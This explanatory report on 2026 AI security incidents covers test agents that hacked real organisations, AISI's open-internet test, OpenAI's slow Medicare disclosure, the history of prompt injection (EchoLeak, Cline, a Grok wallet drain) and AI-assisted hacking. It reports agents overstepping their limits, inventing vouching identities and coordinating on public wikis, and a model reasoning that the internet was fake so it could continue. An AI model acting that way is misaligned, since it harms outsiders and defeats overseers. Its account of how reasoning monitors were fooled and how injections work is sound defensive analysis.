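Whether closing the connection is enough depends partly on why the models behaved as they did. In July Anthropic said that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in its models, and that the models had believed they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew the stronger part of this claim because further experiments made it doubt its evidence, which was what the models had written in their reasoning.

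In one experiment, Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the record of the incident and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the internet was real did not meaningfully change the model's behaviour, although it acknowledged more often that it might do harm. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In another experiment, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual results from the incident without the earlier context, and these copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the original model had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing. Early in the run, the model had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then decided that the internet was fake.

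Irregular takes a milder view. The firm thinks the incident reveals little about any particular model, because the target was so poorly protected that most advanced models could have broken in. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, made a similar point in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks". Both explanations can be partly right. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. But in a test modelled on them, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time, so another gap in isolation would probably matter too.

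### The AI Security Institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately switched on internet access. The agents needed to download tools, and AISI wanted to measure what a model could do under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. It had also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran hacking challenges 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of those runs agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations.

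Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in a single run. In the worst case, an agent proposed malicious code to a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer rejected the code. One agent also left messages inviting other agents to collaborate, and later agents found and reused its accounts. AISI found no resulting harm but admitted that in several cases harm had been only narrowly avoided.

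AISI's security team noticed the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, when general network monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. They had no monitoring for the test itself. Unlike Anthropic's incidents, these were common enough to find by reading a small sample of the records. Reading ten of the 122 records at random would have given a better than even chance of seeing an unauthorised action.

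AISI had good reason to expect trouble. On 21 July it had reported that every model in its hacking tests sometimes cheated, meaning it took an out-of-scope or prohibited action to reach the goal. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs. Also on 21 July, OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face break-in. Four days later, AISI's agents were active on the open internet. AISI may not have had time to build a new monitor, but it could have postponed the test. It already used finer controls on internet access in all its other kinds of test.

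Here the response stopped at the decision stage. AISI had judged open access acceptable for earlier, weaker models, and it now says it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". The staff's delay is partly understandable. OpenAI's announcement described agents using a zero-day to break through a barrier, whereas AISI had chosen to leave that barrier open, so the lesson was less obvious than it looks now. Restricting internet access also makes a test less realistic and could hide a dangerous ability. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety group Apollo Research, defended the experiment as "good science and reasonable practice", but thought purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start.

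### Missing monitors and old news

Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, objected in Scientific American to treating these incidents as the same. OpenAI's agents found a way out, Anthropic's and Meta's models were connected to the internet by accident, and AISI had opened the connection itself. "The common failure was that they weren't being monitored," he said.

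The difference in timing supports him. AISI's general monitoring exposed the problem in three days, while Anthropic's oldest case stayed hidden for about seven months. But a monitor helps only if someone acts on its alerts, and OpenAI let its test continue after the alert of 27 June. Monitors can also make the same mistakes as the models they watch. Anthropic found that a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it judged from that reasoning that nothing real was at stake. In the same retrospective tests, monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour.

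Many security practitioners were unimpressed by the subject. Antani told Axios that the AI companies' "fear-mongering" was causing "a collective eye roll". In Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking*, the head of another security firm blamed "preventable security mistakes". They are probably right that preventing the Irregular failure required no new science. But they also sell protection against this kind of problem, and if the industry already knew about such breakouts, it had done little to publicize them. A firm that publishes a near miss risks embarrassing itself with customers, while its competitors can learn from the incident without taking that risk. After OpenAI admitted something worse, publishing the same story became a good way for a firm to advertise.

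### The Medicare portal

In Australia, most of the delay came after the break-in. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending, not to take a hacking test. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one government health body, then broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes what happened next, based on almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages.

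OpenAI's security team reviewed past runs and had documented the incident by 12 August. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September, and the incident did not come up, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, a Romanian summary of reporting by Guardian Australia. It is unclear whether Altman knew about it. On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and saw the message almost 36 hours later. They began investigating the claim after the weekend and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email.

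OpenAI took 83 days to tell the agency about the break-in, and it knew about it for at least 29 of them. During those 29 days, OpenAI knew of a flaw in a government server that the server's owner did not know about, and anyone else who found it could have used it to get in. Telling the right official would have cost almost nothing, so expense cannot explain the delay.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October. He said staff had treated the incident as a technical problem and wanted to deal with their technical counterparts, according to TVN24's *OpenAI przeprasza*, a Polish article based on the BBC's coverage. He also said OpenAI would now notify victims before it fully understood an incident, which suggests that staff had previously waited until they understood what had happened. After another break-in, the company told the New South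 Wales government within 48 hours.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long", as Kobie (2026) reported in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*. He later called the hack itself minor. In November his government accepted all of a review's 18 recommendations, including mandatory reporting of such incidents, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The federal police had not opened an investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime.

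### How long disclosure takes

Outsiders revealed other OpenAI incidents. In September, four researchers reported that agents on a web research task had spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages on public wikis. Three of the four then described a May attack on RubyGems, which distributes software for the Ruby programming language. In October, the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, found edits by OpenAI agents and failed attempts to exploit one of its tools. Willison notes that the activity on the wikis began on 11 and 12 May, when agents were leaving their first notes on OpenAI's package server. Evidence of agents organising in this way was therefore public two months before the Hugging Face break-in.

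Two kinds of delay are involved, because an operator first has to discover what its agents did and then has to tell someone.

| Incident | First known action to discovery | Discovery to disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's test | 3 days | 7 days |
| Anthropic, three incidents found in July | about 3 months for the earliest | 6 days |
| Anthropic, January incident | about 7 months | about a month |
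| Google | 1 to 3 months | 7 to 11 weeks |
| OpenAI, Medicare | up to 54 days | at least 29 days, to the agency |

Faster reporting would have made little difference to Anthropic's three incidents, because most of the delay came before anyone knew about them. It would have made much more difference to Google's and to the Medicare case.

Manifold Security has compiled the broadest figures on delay, covering 59 publicly reported incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents caused harm their operators had not intended. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the median time from the first action to disclosure was 70 days, and that 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause. Manifold sells security products for AI agents (SiliconANGLE, *Manifest platform from Manifold targets AI agent supply chain security gaps*, 2026),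 so it benefits if customers think the problem is serious.

The median also combines the time to discovery with the time to disclosure, so it cannot show how much of the delay was deliberate. It leaves out undisclosed incidents, which may well include the longest delays. The number of incidents also depends heavily on what counts as one. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research group, recorded 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, or about 340 in total, which is nearly six times Manifold's total for fifteen months.

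## Prompt injection: a known weakness with no complete fix

The agents in these tests attacked outsiders while working on tasks their operators had set. An outsider can also take control of someone else's agent through prompt injection, which means putting instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read. OpenAI's leaders did not know about the message board when they restarted their tests in July, but AI developers have understood prompt injection for years and publicly agree that it is dangerous. They still release products that are vulnerable to it, and nobody has been able to offer a complete fix.

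### Instructions and data in one prompt

A prompt is the text that a language model receives as input. Suppose a recruiter uses a model to score job applications. Her software combines the text of each CV with an instruction to judge whether it meets the requirements, and sends both to the model as one prompt. An applicant who hides a sentence in his CV telling the model to approve him may get an interview. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, uses this example to explain indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker never interacts with the AI system directly. The centre published his analysis, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in December 2025.

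Programmers had met a similar problem before. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. A badly written website inserts the text a visitor enters in a form directly into an SQL command, so the visitor can type text that the database runs as a command, and perhaps copy or change every record. The remedy is a parameterised query, which sends the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. The database then treats the text as data whatever it contains, so the programmer doesn't have to guess what attackers will type.

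Language models have no equivalent of the parameterised queries that eliminate SQL injection. A model breaks the whole prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly predicts the next one. David C points out that nothing in this process distinguishes an instruction from data. Developers can train a model to give some instructions priority, mark outside text as data, or search it for attacks. These measures make the model more likely to behave as if the distinction existed, but can't guarantee that it will. David C thinks it "very possible" that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection in the way that developers can eliminate SQL injection.

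David C suggests thinking of the model as a confused deputy, a security term for a program that an outsider tricks into using its special privileges on the outsider's behalf. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". Designers should therefore ask what would happen if an attacker had direct access to every tool the model can use.

### Warnings since 2022

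In September 2022, the data scientist Riley Goodside showed on Twitter that a sentence inside a text to be translated could make OpenAI's GPT-3 abandon the translation and write something else. Willison (2022) named the problem in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* and compared it with SQL injection. Three days after Willison's post, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work, and people soon got it to threaten to overthrow the president. The Decoder noted that the attack was easy to copy and required no programming knowledge.

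Willison hoped that developers would build something like a parameterised query for language models. But one version of GPT-3 already accepted instructions and input separately, and attacks on it still worked. In April 2023 he wrote that such a fix looked "extremely difficult, if not impossible" given how language models were then designed.

A filter that stops most attacks can still be beaten by an attacker who keeps trying. *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (Willison, 2022) argues that if a defence worked in 99% of cases, someone would eventually find an attack that got through. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 95% chance in 300. Cutting the chance per attempt to 0.1% lowers the chance of success in 100 attempts to about 10%, but 1,000 attempts bring it back to 63%. Real attempts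 are not independent, because attackers learn from their failures. Defenders can also learn from failed attempts, and David C recommends watching for them as an early sign of an attack.

By 2023, researchers were warning about indirect prompt injection attacks on real products. Greshake and colleagues covered these attacks in *Not what you've signed up for*. *AgentRedBench* (2026), a study of attacks on agents connected to business software, cites that paper.

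Companies still gave models access to more and more of their users' accounts. Microsoft 365 Copilot, which reads email and office documents, was on the market by late 2024. In October 2025 OpenAI launched Atlas, a browser with an agent that can click and type for the user. Researchers soon showed that a few words hidden in a Google Doc could manipulate the agent (Fortune, 2025). Brave, which makes a competing browser, warned that all AI browsers were vulnerable to such attacks.

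Two months after the launch, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) conceded that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The company also wrote that it had been working on defences long before the launch. It had therefore understood the warning and released the browser with protections it knew to be incomplete.

As one of these protections, OpenAI attacked its own agent. It used reinforcement learning to train a model to write malicious text. The model could test each draft on a simulation of the browser agent, read the agent's reasoning, and revise the draft. In one test, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but the agent read a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI retrained the agent against such attacks and gave the new version to all Atlas users.

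OpenAI did not publish the attacks' success rate from before or after the retraining, so outsiders cannot tell how much safer Atlas became. To make such a figure useful, OpenAI would also have to report how many attempts the attacker was allowed and whether the attacker could adapt, since an agent that resists a fixed set of attacks may still fail against an attacker who keeps improving one.

Prompt injection was still a weakness in July 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days that month. One target was Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent.

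### EchoLeak, January to June 2025

Aim Security, a startup that sells protection for AI systems, spent about three months examining Microsoft's Copilot and in January 2025 found a flaw it named EchoLeak. An outsider could send a Copilot user an innocent-looking email containing hidden instructions. When Copilot read the email, it could follow the instructions, collect information from the company's emails, spreadsheets and chats, and pass it to the attacker. The user did not have to click on anything (Goldman, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, 2025). Microsoft had anticipated this kind of attack, but the case study *EchoLeak* (2025) describes how it got past the company's prompt injection filter and two other defences.

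Microsoft took five months to understand and fix the flaw Aim reported, even though it wanted to act. It tried a first fix in April but found further problems in May. Aim waited until Microsoft had finished before publishing the flaw on 11 June. Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, told Goldman that five months was "on the (very) high side" and that it had taken time to involve the right teams at Microsoft and explain an unfamiliar kind of flaw to them.

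OpenAI was faster to fix ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, which could search a user's Gmail account. Researchers reported it in June 2025 and OpenAI fixed it in early August, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). This suggests that the Copilot fix did not have to take five months, although that flaw may have been harder to repair. Both companies run these products on their own servers, so they could protect every customer at once, with no patch to install.

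Specialists disagreed about how serious EchoLeak was. Microsoft rated it 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (GCVE, 2025). A US government assessment three days after publication listed no exploitation, and Microsoft said its customers were unaffected.

That is good news, but a victim might not have noticed an attack. In both EchoLeak and ShadowLeak, the stolen data could leave through the provider's servers, so the customer's security staff might have found nothing unusual on their own machines. They would have had to rely on Microsoft or OpenAI to detect the theft.

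Microsoft's fix also left the underlying weakness in place. Gruss said the weakness exists because agents handle trusted and untrusted material together, and that a lasting solution would need either extra controls around each agent or a new design that better separates the two kinds of material. He was more hopeful about such a design than David C was, but did not claim that anyone had built one.

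### The harm in 2026

The most thoroughly documented attack of 2026 involved Cline, an open-source programming assistant. Its developers use GitHub, a website where anyone can post bug reports and requests, called issues. On 21 December 2025, 13 days after David C's warning, they added an AI agent with broad privileges to sort these issues. Adnan Khan reported in *Clinejection* that until 9 February 2026, anyone with a GitHub account could have used the agent to tamper with Cline's official releases.

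Khan, a security researcher, had reported the flaw to the developers but got no response, according to *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026). He published his findings on 9 February, and the developers removed the agent. On 17 February someone used a stolen credential to release a tampered version of Cline. It was available for about eight hours (3:26 to 11:30 a.m. Pacific time, according to SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*). Anyone who installed it also got OpenClaw, a separate AI agent with full access to the computer.

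Khan's warning was specific, and part of the remedy was easy. The developers closed the vulnerability but did not make sure they had replaced every credential an intruder might have taken. The stolen credential still worked eight days after Khan published, and they cancelled it only after the attack. If they had replaced it on 9 February, the release on 17 February would have failed.

Khan's research may also have helped the attacker. According to *AI coding assistant Cline compromised, installs OpenClaw*, Khan said that he had tested the flaw on a copy of the project and that someone else found his demonstration there and used it against Cline. One report listed by the AI Incident Database calls the exact route "suspected". Researchers who get no answer must choose between staying silent, which leaves users unable to protect themselves, and publishing, which also informs attackers.

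The damage is easy to overstate. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads, but one machine can download a program more than once. OpenClaw is also a legitimate program, though its users normally choose to install it. An attacker with the same access could have distributed something much worse. In either case, the harm would have fallen mainly on Cline's users, who had no say in what the issue-sorting agent was allowed to do.

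In another attack, in early May 2026, someone used a message on X to make two AI agents, xAI's Grok and a cryptocurrency agent called Bankrbot, transfer tokens worth $150,000 to $200,000. The figures come from an AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026). The attacker had unlocked the wallet's transfer functions from outside. Bankr's founder said that nobody at xAI administered the wallet and that only Grok's X account controlled it, according to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*. Bankr later recovered about 80% of the money.

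### Rehberger's argument

These losses are small for a weakness that had been public for more than three years. The security researcher Johann Rehberger thinks companies are drawing the wrong conclusion from such a record. Willison (2025) summarised Rehberger's essay in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. "Normalization of deviance" is Diane Vaughan's term for how people come to accept departures from safe practice because nothing bad followed earlier ones.

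Rehberger points out that language models do not reliably follow instructions, especially when an attacker can influence what they read. He argues that companies still let model output trigger important actions, and because nothing usually goes wrong, they gradually relax or drop their supervision. In his words, "organizations confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

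How much a year without a successful attack proves about an AI agent's security depends on how many people attacked it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company thinks its agent is equally likely to be strong, with each attack having a 0.1% chance of success, or weak, with each having a 30% chance. If one attack was made last year and it failed, the company's confidence that the agent is strong should rise only from 50% to 59%. If 20 independent attacks all failed, it should be more than 99% confident. A company that doesn't know how many attacks it faced can't tell which conclusion to draw.

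The small number of past attacks is also a poor guide to future risk if attacks are becoming more common. Underhill reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) that criminals were developing tools for indirect prompt injection by August 2026. Even an established company has planted instructions for other people's agents. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), Alibaba Cloud had tried to counter abuse by sending agents prompts that asked for data from their users' machines, and said in December 2026 that it would stop.

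Rehberger's logic is right, but it is harder to show that companies reason this way. OpenAI said that attackers would keep adapting, and it spent money looking for new attacks. It did not cite a lack of successful attacks as evidence that Atlas was safe. The Cline developers' decision to give their agent broad privileges fits Rehberger's account better, but it may have been due to haste or ignorance. David C reports that many experienced security professionals mistakenly think prompt injection resembles SQL injection. Someone who believes that an ordinary programming fix exists could take the same risk without being reassured by a lack of attacks.

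### Accepting the remaining risk

OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams, which also have no complete solution. People still use email despite scams, and an agent may likewise be useful enough to justify some risk if it has limited permissions and asks before doing anything important. OpenAI advises users to keep the agent logged out of websites it does not need, give it narrow tasks and check its requests for confirmation. David C accepts that some risk will remain, but says a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that cannot tolerate that risk.

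The argument for limited permissions is the most convincing part of this reply. David C quotes a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model is processing someone's text, it should have no more privileges than that person. Under this rule, an agent reading a stranger's GitHub issue could not have reached anything that would let it tamper with Cline's releases. Sorting issues does not require that access, so the developers would have lost almost nothing. The rule would limit Copilot much more, because people buy it to read an email and search the company's files for the answer. Neither agent had strict permissions, so neither case is evidence that they fail.

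Asking the user to confirm actions has a weaker record. It protects the user only if the agent stops at the right moment, and EchoLeak required no action from the user. Salt Labs tested Manus, an AI agent connected to Gmail, and found that it could run an attacker's code before warning its owner about the malicious email. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports that the makers have since fixed the flaw. OpenAI says its agent is designed to ask before sending an email, but does not explain whether the agent asked before sending the resignation letter in OpenAI's own test. People who receive many harmless requests may also start approving them without reading, much as operators stop trusting an alarm that is usually false.

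Usefulness clearly matters to users. TechRadar cites a 2026 survey by the security company Menlo in which 36% of consumers had given agents access to their email, but only 20% to financial accounts. This suggests that many people take more care when they have more to lose. Companies were cautious too, at least in 2025, when Gruss, who had protection to sell them, said that every large company he knew was "terrified" of putting agents into regular use.

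Whether the risk is worth taking depends on numbers customers rarely have. If an assistant saves a company $5 million a year and a leak would cost it $100 million, the assistant is worthwhile as long as the yearly chance of a leak is below 5%. A customer could not tell from OpenAI's account of its defences whether that chance is 1% or 10%. This uncertainty hardly matters for an agent that only summarises public web pages, because an attacker would gain little by controlling it, but it matters a great deal for an agent that reads strangers' messages and can also publish software or move money.

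The history of SQL injection is a reason to doubt that companies will quickly apply even the available precautions. Attackers could exploit it from the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on SQL and few had dealt with the risk. According to David C, safer defaults came only after a decade of break-ins and data leaks, even though SQL injection, unlike prompt injection, has a reliable fix.

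## AI-assisted hacking: forecasts since 2018 and the response to them

Attackers can also use AI to break into ordinary software, and researchers warned of this before anyone had publicly documented a case. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Brundage, Avin and colleagues considered what criminals and governments might do with AI that already existed or seemed plausible within five years. The 26 authors came from universities, AI companies and research groups. Two, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, later co-founded Anthropic.

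Their main argument was that AI would cheaply do much of the work an attack requires. A criminal who wants to send convincing personal emails has to research each victim, and so must choose between a few good attacks and many poor ones. With AI, more people could attack, and they could attack more often and target victims who had not been worth the effort before.

### Scoring the 2018 forecast

| Prediction | Outcome by December 2026 |
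|---|---|
| Automated, personalised phishing and fraud | Came true |
| Imitated voices used for impersonation | Came true |
| Faster discovery of vulnerabilities, and code to exploit them | Came true |
| Hacking with little human direction | Largely came true, from 2025 |
| Attacks on the weaknesses of AI systems themselves | Came true, notably through prompt injection, which the authors did not name |
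| Crowds of bots that imitate human visitors to overwhelm a website | Unclear |

The evidence on fraud is the easiest to count. The FBI received more than 22,000 complaints mentioning AI in 2025, with losses of $893 million (iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*). Those losses were about 4% of all losses reported to it that year, though the FBI thinks the true share could be higher. Criminals have also used AI-generated voice messages to pose as senior American officials, in a campaign the FBI traces to 2023 (National Law Review's *FBI Warns of Increase in AI-Generated Impersonations of Senior U.S. Officials* (2025)).

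Automated hacking took longer. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that in 2023 models could do cyber tasks suited to someone with less than a year's experience, and that they first completed expert-level tasks in 2025. The five-year forecast, which ran to early 2023, was right about the direction but somewhat early. In a survey at the Black Hat security conference, 62% of respondents had expected attackers to use AI within 12 months. Nobody can say whether they were right, because victims often cannot tell whether an AI or a person carried out an attack.

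Brundage and colleagues also made four recommendations. They said policymakers should work closely with technical researchers, and AI researchers should take misuse seriously and warn the people it might affect. They also said AI developers should borrow good practices from fields such as computer security, and a wider range of people should join the discussion.

Governments and companies have adopted much of what the 2018 report recommended. Britain set up AISI to test models, OpenAI attacks its own products to find their flaws, and some developers now limit the release of their strongest hacking models. It is hard to know how much of this the report caused. Its recommendations were easy to follow loosely because none of them gave a named organisation a task, a deadline or a budget. The report was a general forecast rather than a specific warning, and it said openly that it was drawing attention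 to ideas, not making detailed proposals.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected people using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into other organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

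The hackers chose the targets and told Claude that they worked for security firms carrying out defensive tests. Their software divided each operation into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own. Claude searched for vulnerabilities, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen credentials and sorted the stolen data by value. People approved the move from searching to breaking in, the use of stolen credentials, and the final choice of what to take.

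Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, but it does not say what it counted as a unit of work. In one of its examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes, so the human share of the time was about 4%. The human share of the important decisions was much larger. The hackers also had to check Claude's results because it made things up, such as claiming to have obtained credentials that did not work and presenting public information as a discovery.

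The deception worked until the activity had persisted long enough to trigger Anthropic's detection systems, though Anthropic does not say how long that took. Over the next ten days it banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It also improved the programs that flag suspicious use. Anthropic had recently argued that AI had become useful to attackers, citing tests in which models' cyber abilities doubled in six months. It had therefore expected this kind of misuse, and wrote that it was struck mainly by how quickly the misuse had happened at scale.

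Outside experts disputed both the importance of the campaign and the way Anthropic reported it. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the digital traces that let other organisations check whether the same attackers have been in their systems. Another researcher, Daniel Card, called the report a "marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Anthropic's competitor Meta, told a US senator he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture" (The Stack).

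Beaumont's complaint is the strongest. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had promised to publish such cases to help others strengthen their defences, and a list of the traces the attack left would have helped more than a percentage. Anthropic says it shared information with the organisations affected, but a company it did not contact had few traces to search for.

Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, doubted the claim itself. In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, he asked why models would give attackers what they want 90% of the time when the same models frustrate everyone else. Part of the answer may be that the attackers tolerated many failures, since they got into only a few of their 30 targets. Anthropic is still the only source for the 80% to 90% figure.

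### Automated intrusions in late 2026

A year later, the FBI added to evidence that had until then come from a single AI company. On 13 November 2026 it issued an alert about ARTEX, a free program that uses AI agents to test networks for weaknesses. JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprints part of the text. The FBI wrote that various attackers had been using ARTEX since at least August, and that some had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. The program let people "with minimal technical expertise" attack several organisations at once, much as forecast in 2018. In South Korea, attackers stole personal information on about 67,000 people from financial institutions.

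ARTEX has no AI model of its own and connects to other companies' models. The FBI found that attackers mostly chose Chinese ones, especially DeepSeek's Flash models, which are capable and cheap and had no visible safeguards when users described the work as security testing. ARTEX's developer released it in July and withdrew it on 8 October after reports of abuse (NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat*). By then other people had copied and modified it, so the withdrawal came too late to stop the abuse.

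Some of the alert's figures sound worse than they are. Attackers tried to sign in to more than 2,250 customer accounts after compromising a backup service, but IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* points out that these were not confirmed breaches. Researchers found over 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, but nobody knows how many belonged to criminals. Amazon recorded agents on decoy systems stealing credentials for paid AI models and using them to fund further searches. Amazon had only moderate confidence that ARTEX was involved, and could not verify what the agents claimed to have done elsewhere.

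On 5 December the FBI warned again of AI-assisted campaigns, this time against organisations including government and law enforcement since October. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said that week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). American officials increasingly suspect that hackers linked to China used ARTEX to enter systems at the CIA, the FBI and the Agriculture Department, but no agency has publicly confirmed China's involvement and China denies it (Hindustan Times, *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets*).

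### The PHP flaws

PHP is a programming language that runs on the servers behind about 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026 its developers released patches for two vulnerabilities that could let an outsider take over a server without logging in. Someone had identified some of the underlying faults in 2024 but judged them too complex to exploit. In early August 2026 researchers at the security firm Calif built working attacks, partly with the help of advanced AI models. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* quotes Sagi Tzadik of Wiz, a security company that found the flaws independently, as saying that no human attacker could have used the bug.

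The 2024 judgement may well have been correct at the time. But a decision to leave a flaw alone because it is too hard to exploit depends on the tools attackers have, so somebody has to review it when those tools improve. AISI made a similar mistake when it kept internet access open for stronger models.

This time people acted on the warning. PHP's developers, OpenAI, Wiz, cloud companies and government agencies worked for about two months on the patches and on temporary protections (MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws*). Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, began blocking the attacks about nine hours before the announcement, including for non-paying customers. CISA and the US National Security Agency told organisations to patch immediately or take affected systems offline (ExecutiveGov's *NSA, CISA Urge Immediate Patching of PHP2Shell Flaws*).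 Britain took 32 government services offline, largely as a precaution.

Cloudflare saw tens of thousands of attempted attacks in the first 45 minutes and then millions. Three days after the announcement, the PHP Foundation said it knew of no successful attacks, although Amazon had described the flaw as "being broadly exploited in the wild". The two statements may differ only because Amazon was counting attempts.

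However, the flaws did not stay completely secret. Amazon's decoys caught attempts to exploit them before the announcement, and the company does not know how the attackers had learned of them (Mint's *Decade-old PHP bug puts websites at risk*). One of the many organisations that had to know in order to help may have leaked the information, but nobody has shown this.

### A warning with an approximate date

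Most forecasts about AI misuse describe what might happen but not when. AISI published work in July 2026 that is more useful because it helps with timing. Developers can monitor and ban users of closed models, which run on the developers' own computers, but not users of open-weight models, who can also remove the safeguards. If open-weight models reliably match closed ones after a certain delay, that delay gives a rough date by which attackers will have each new closed-model ability without safeguards.

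AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The best open-weight model it tested was GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier. AISI also had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it thought would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in this attack as Opus 4.5, which had come out nearly seven months before it.

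The estimate is rough. AISI reported on only two open-weight models, and it regards the simulated networks, which lacked active defenders, as weaker evidence because it had few of them. In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. With a lag of four to seven months, open-weight models would match those jumps between August and November 2026, but AISI says its results do not predict whether they will. A later open-weight model, Kimi K3, beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin in a joint British and American test, according to The Decoder. Defenders may therefore have more time than the estimate suggests.

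They may also get less time, because some attackers do not have to wait. GTG-1002 used a closed model by lying to it, and Amazon observed thieves stealing access to commercial models.

Whether four to seven months is enough depends on how fast people patch. In December 2025 attackers began exploiting React2Shell, a serious flaw in software for building websites, within hours of its disclosure. The Shadowserver Foundation, which scans the internet for vulnerable machines, found 77,664 vulnerable addresses on 5 December and 28,964 on 7 December, a fall of 63% in two days, according to The Hacker News' *Weekly Recap* (2025). At that pace the number would halve every 34 hours, and the last address would be safe after a little over three weeks.

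Patching almost certainly slows over time, because attentive owners patch first. Suppose, with invented figures, that a tenth of the original addresses belong to neglected machines, and that owners fix half of the rest that are still vulnerable every six months. About 4,900 addresses would still be vulnerable after four months and about 3,500 after seven. For these machines, the difference between AISI's low and high estimates hardly matters.

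Before anyone can install a patch, someone must also find the flaw and repair it. For PHP, the patches came about 11 weeks after the first working attacks. If defenders had started on the day a closed model first showed the necessary ability, a four-month lead would have left them about 6 weeks to install the patches, and a seven-month lead about 19 weeks. Microsoft took five months to repair EchoLeak, which is longer than the four-month lead.

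Defenders have two deadlines. They have months to search for flaws, write patches and replace old software. But once a patch is public, attackers can study it to find the flaw, so operators have only hours or days to install it. An organisation that takes three weeks to approve an update will miss the second deadline even if it has extra months of warning.

### Who has to act

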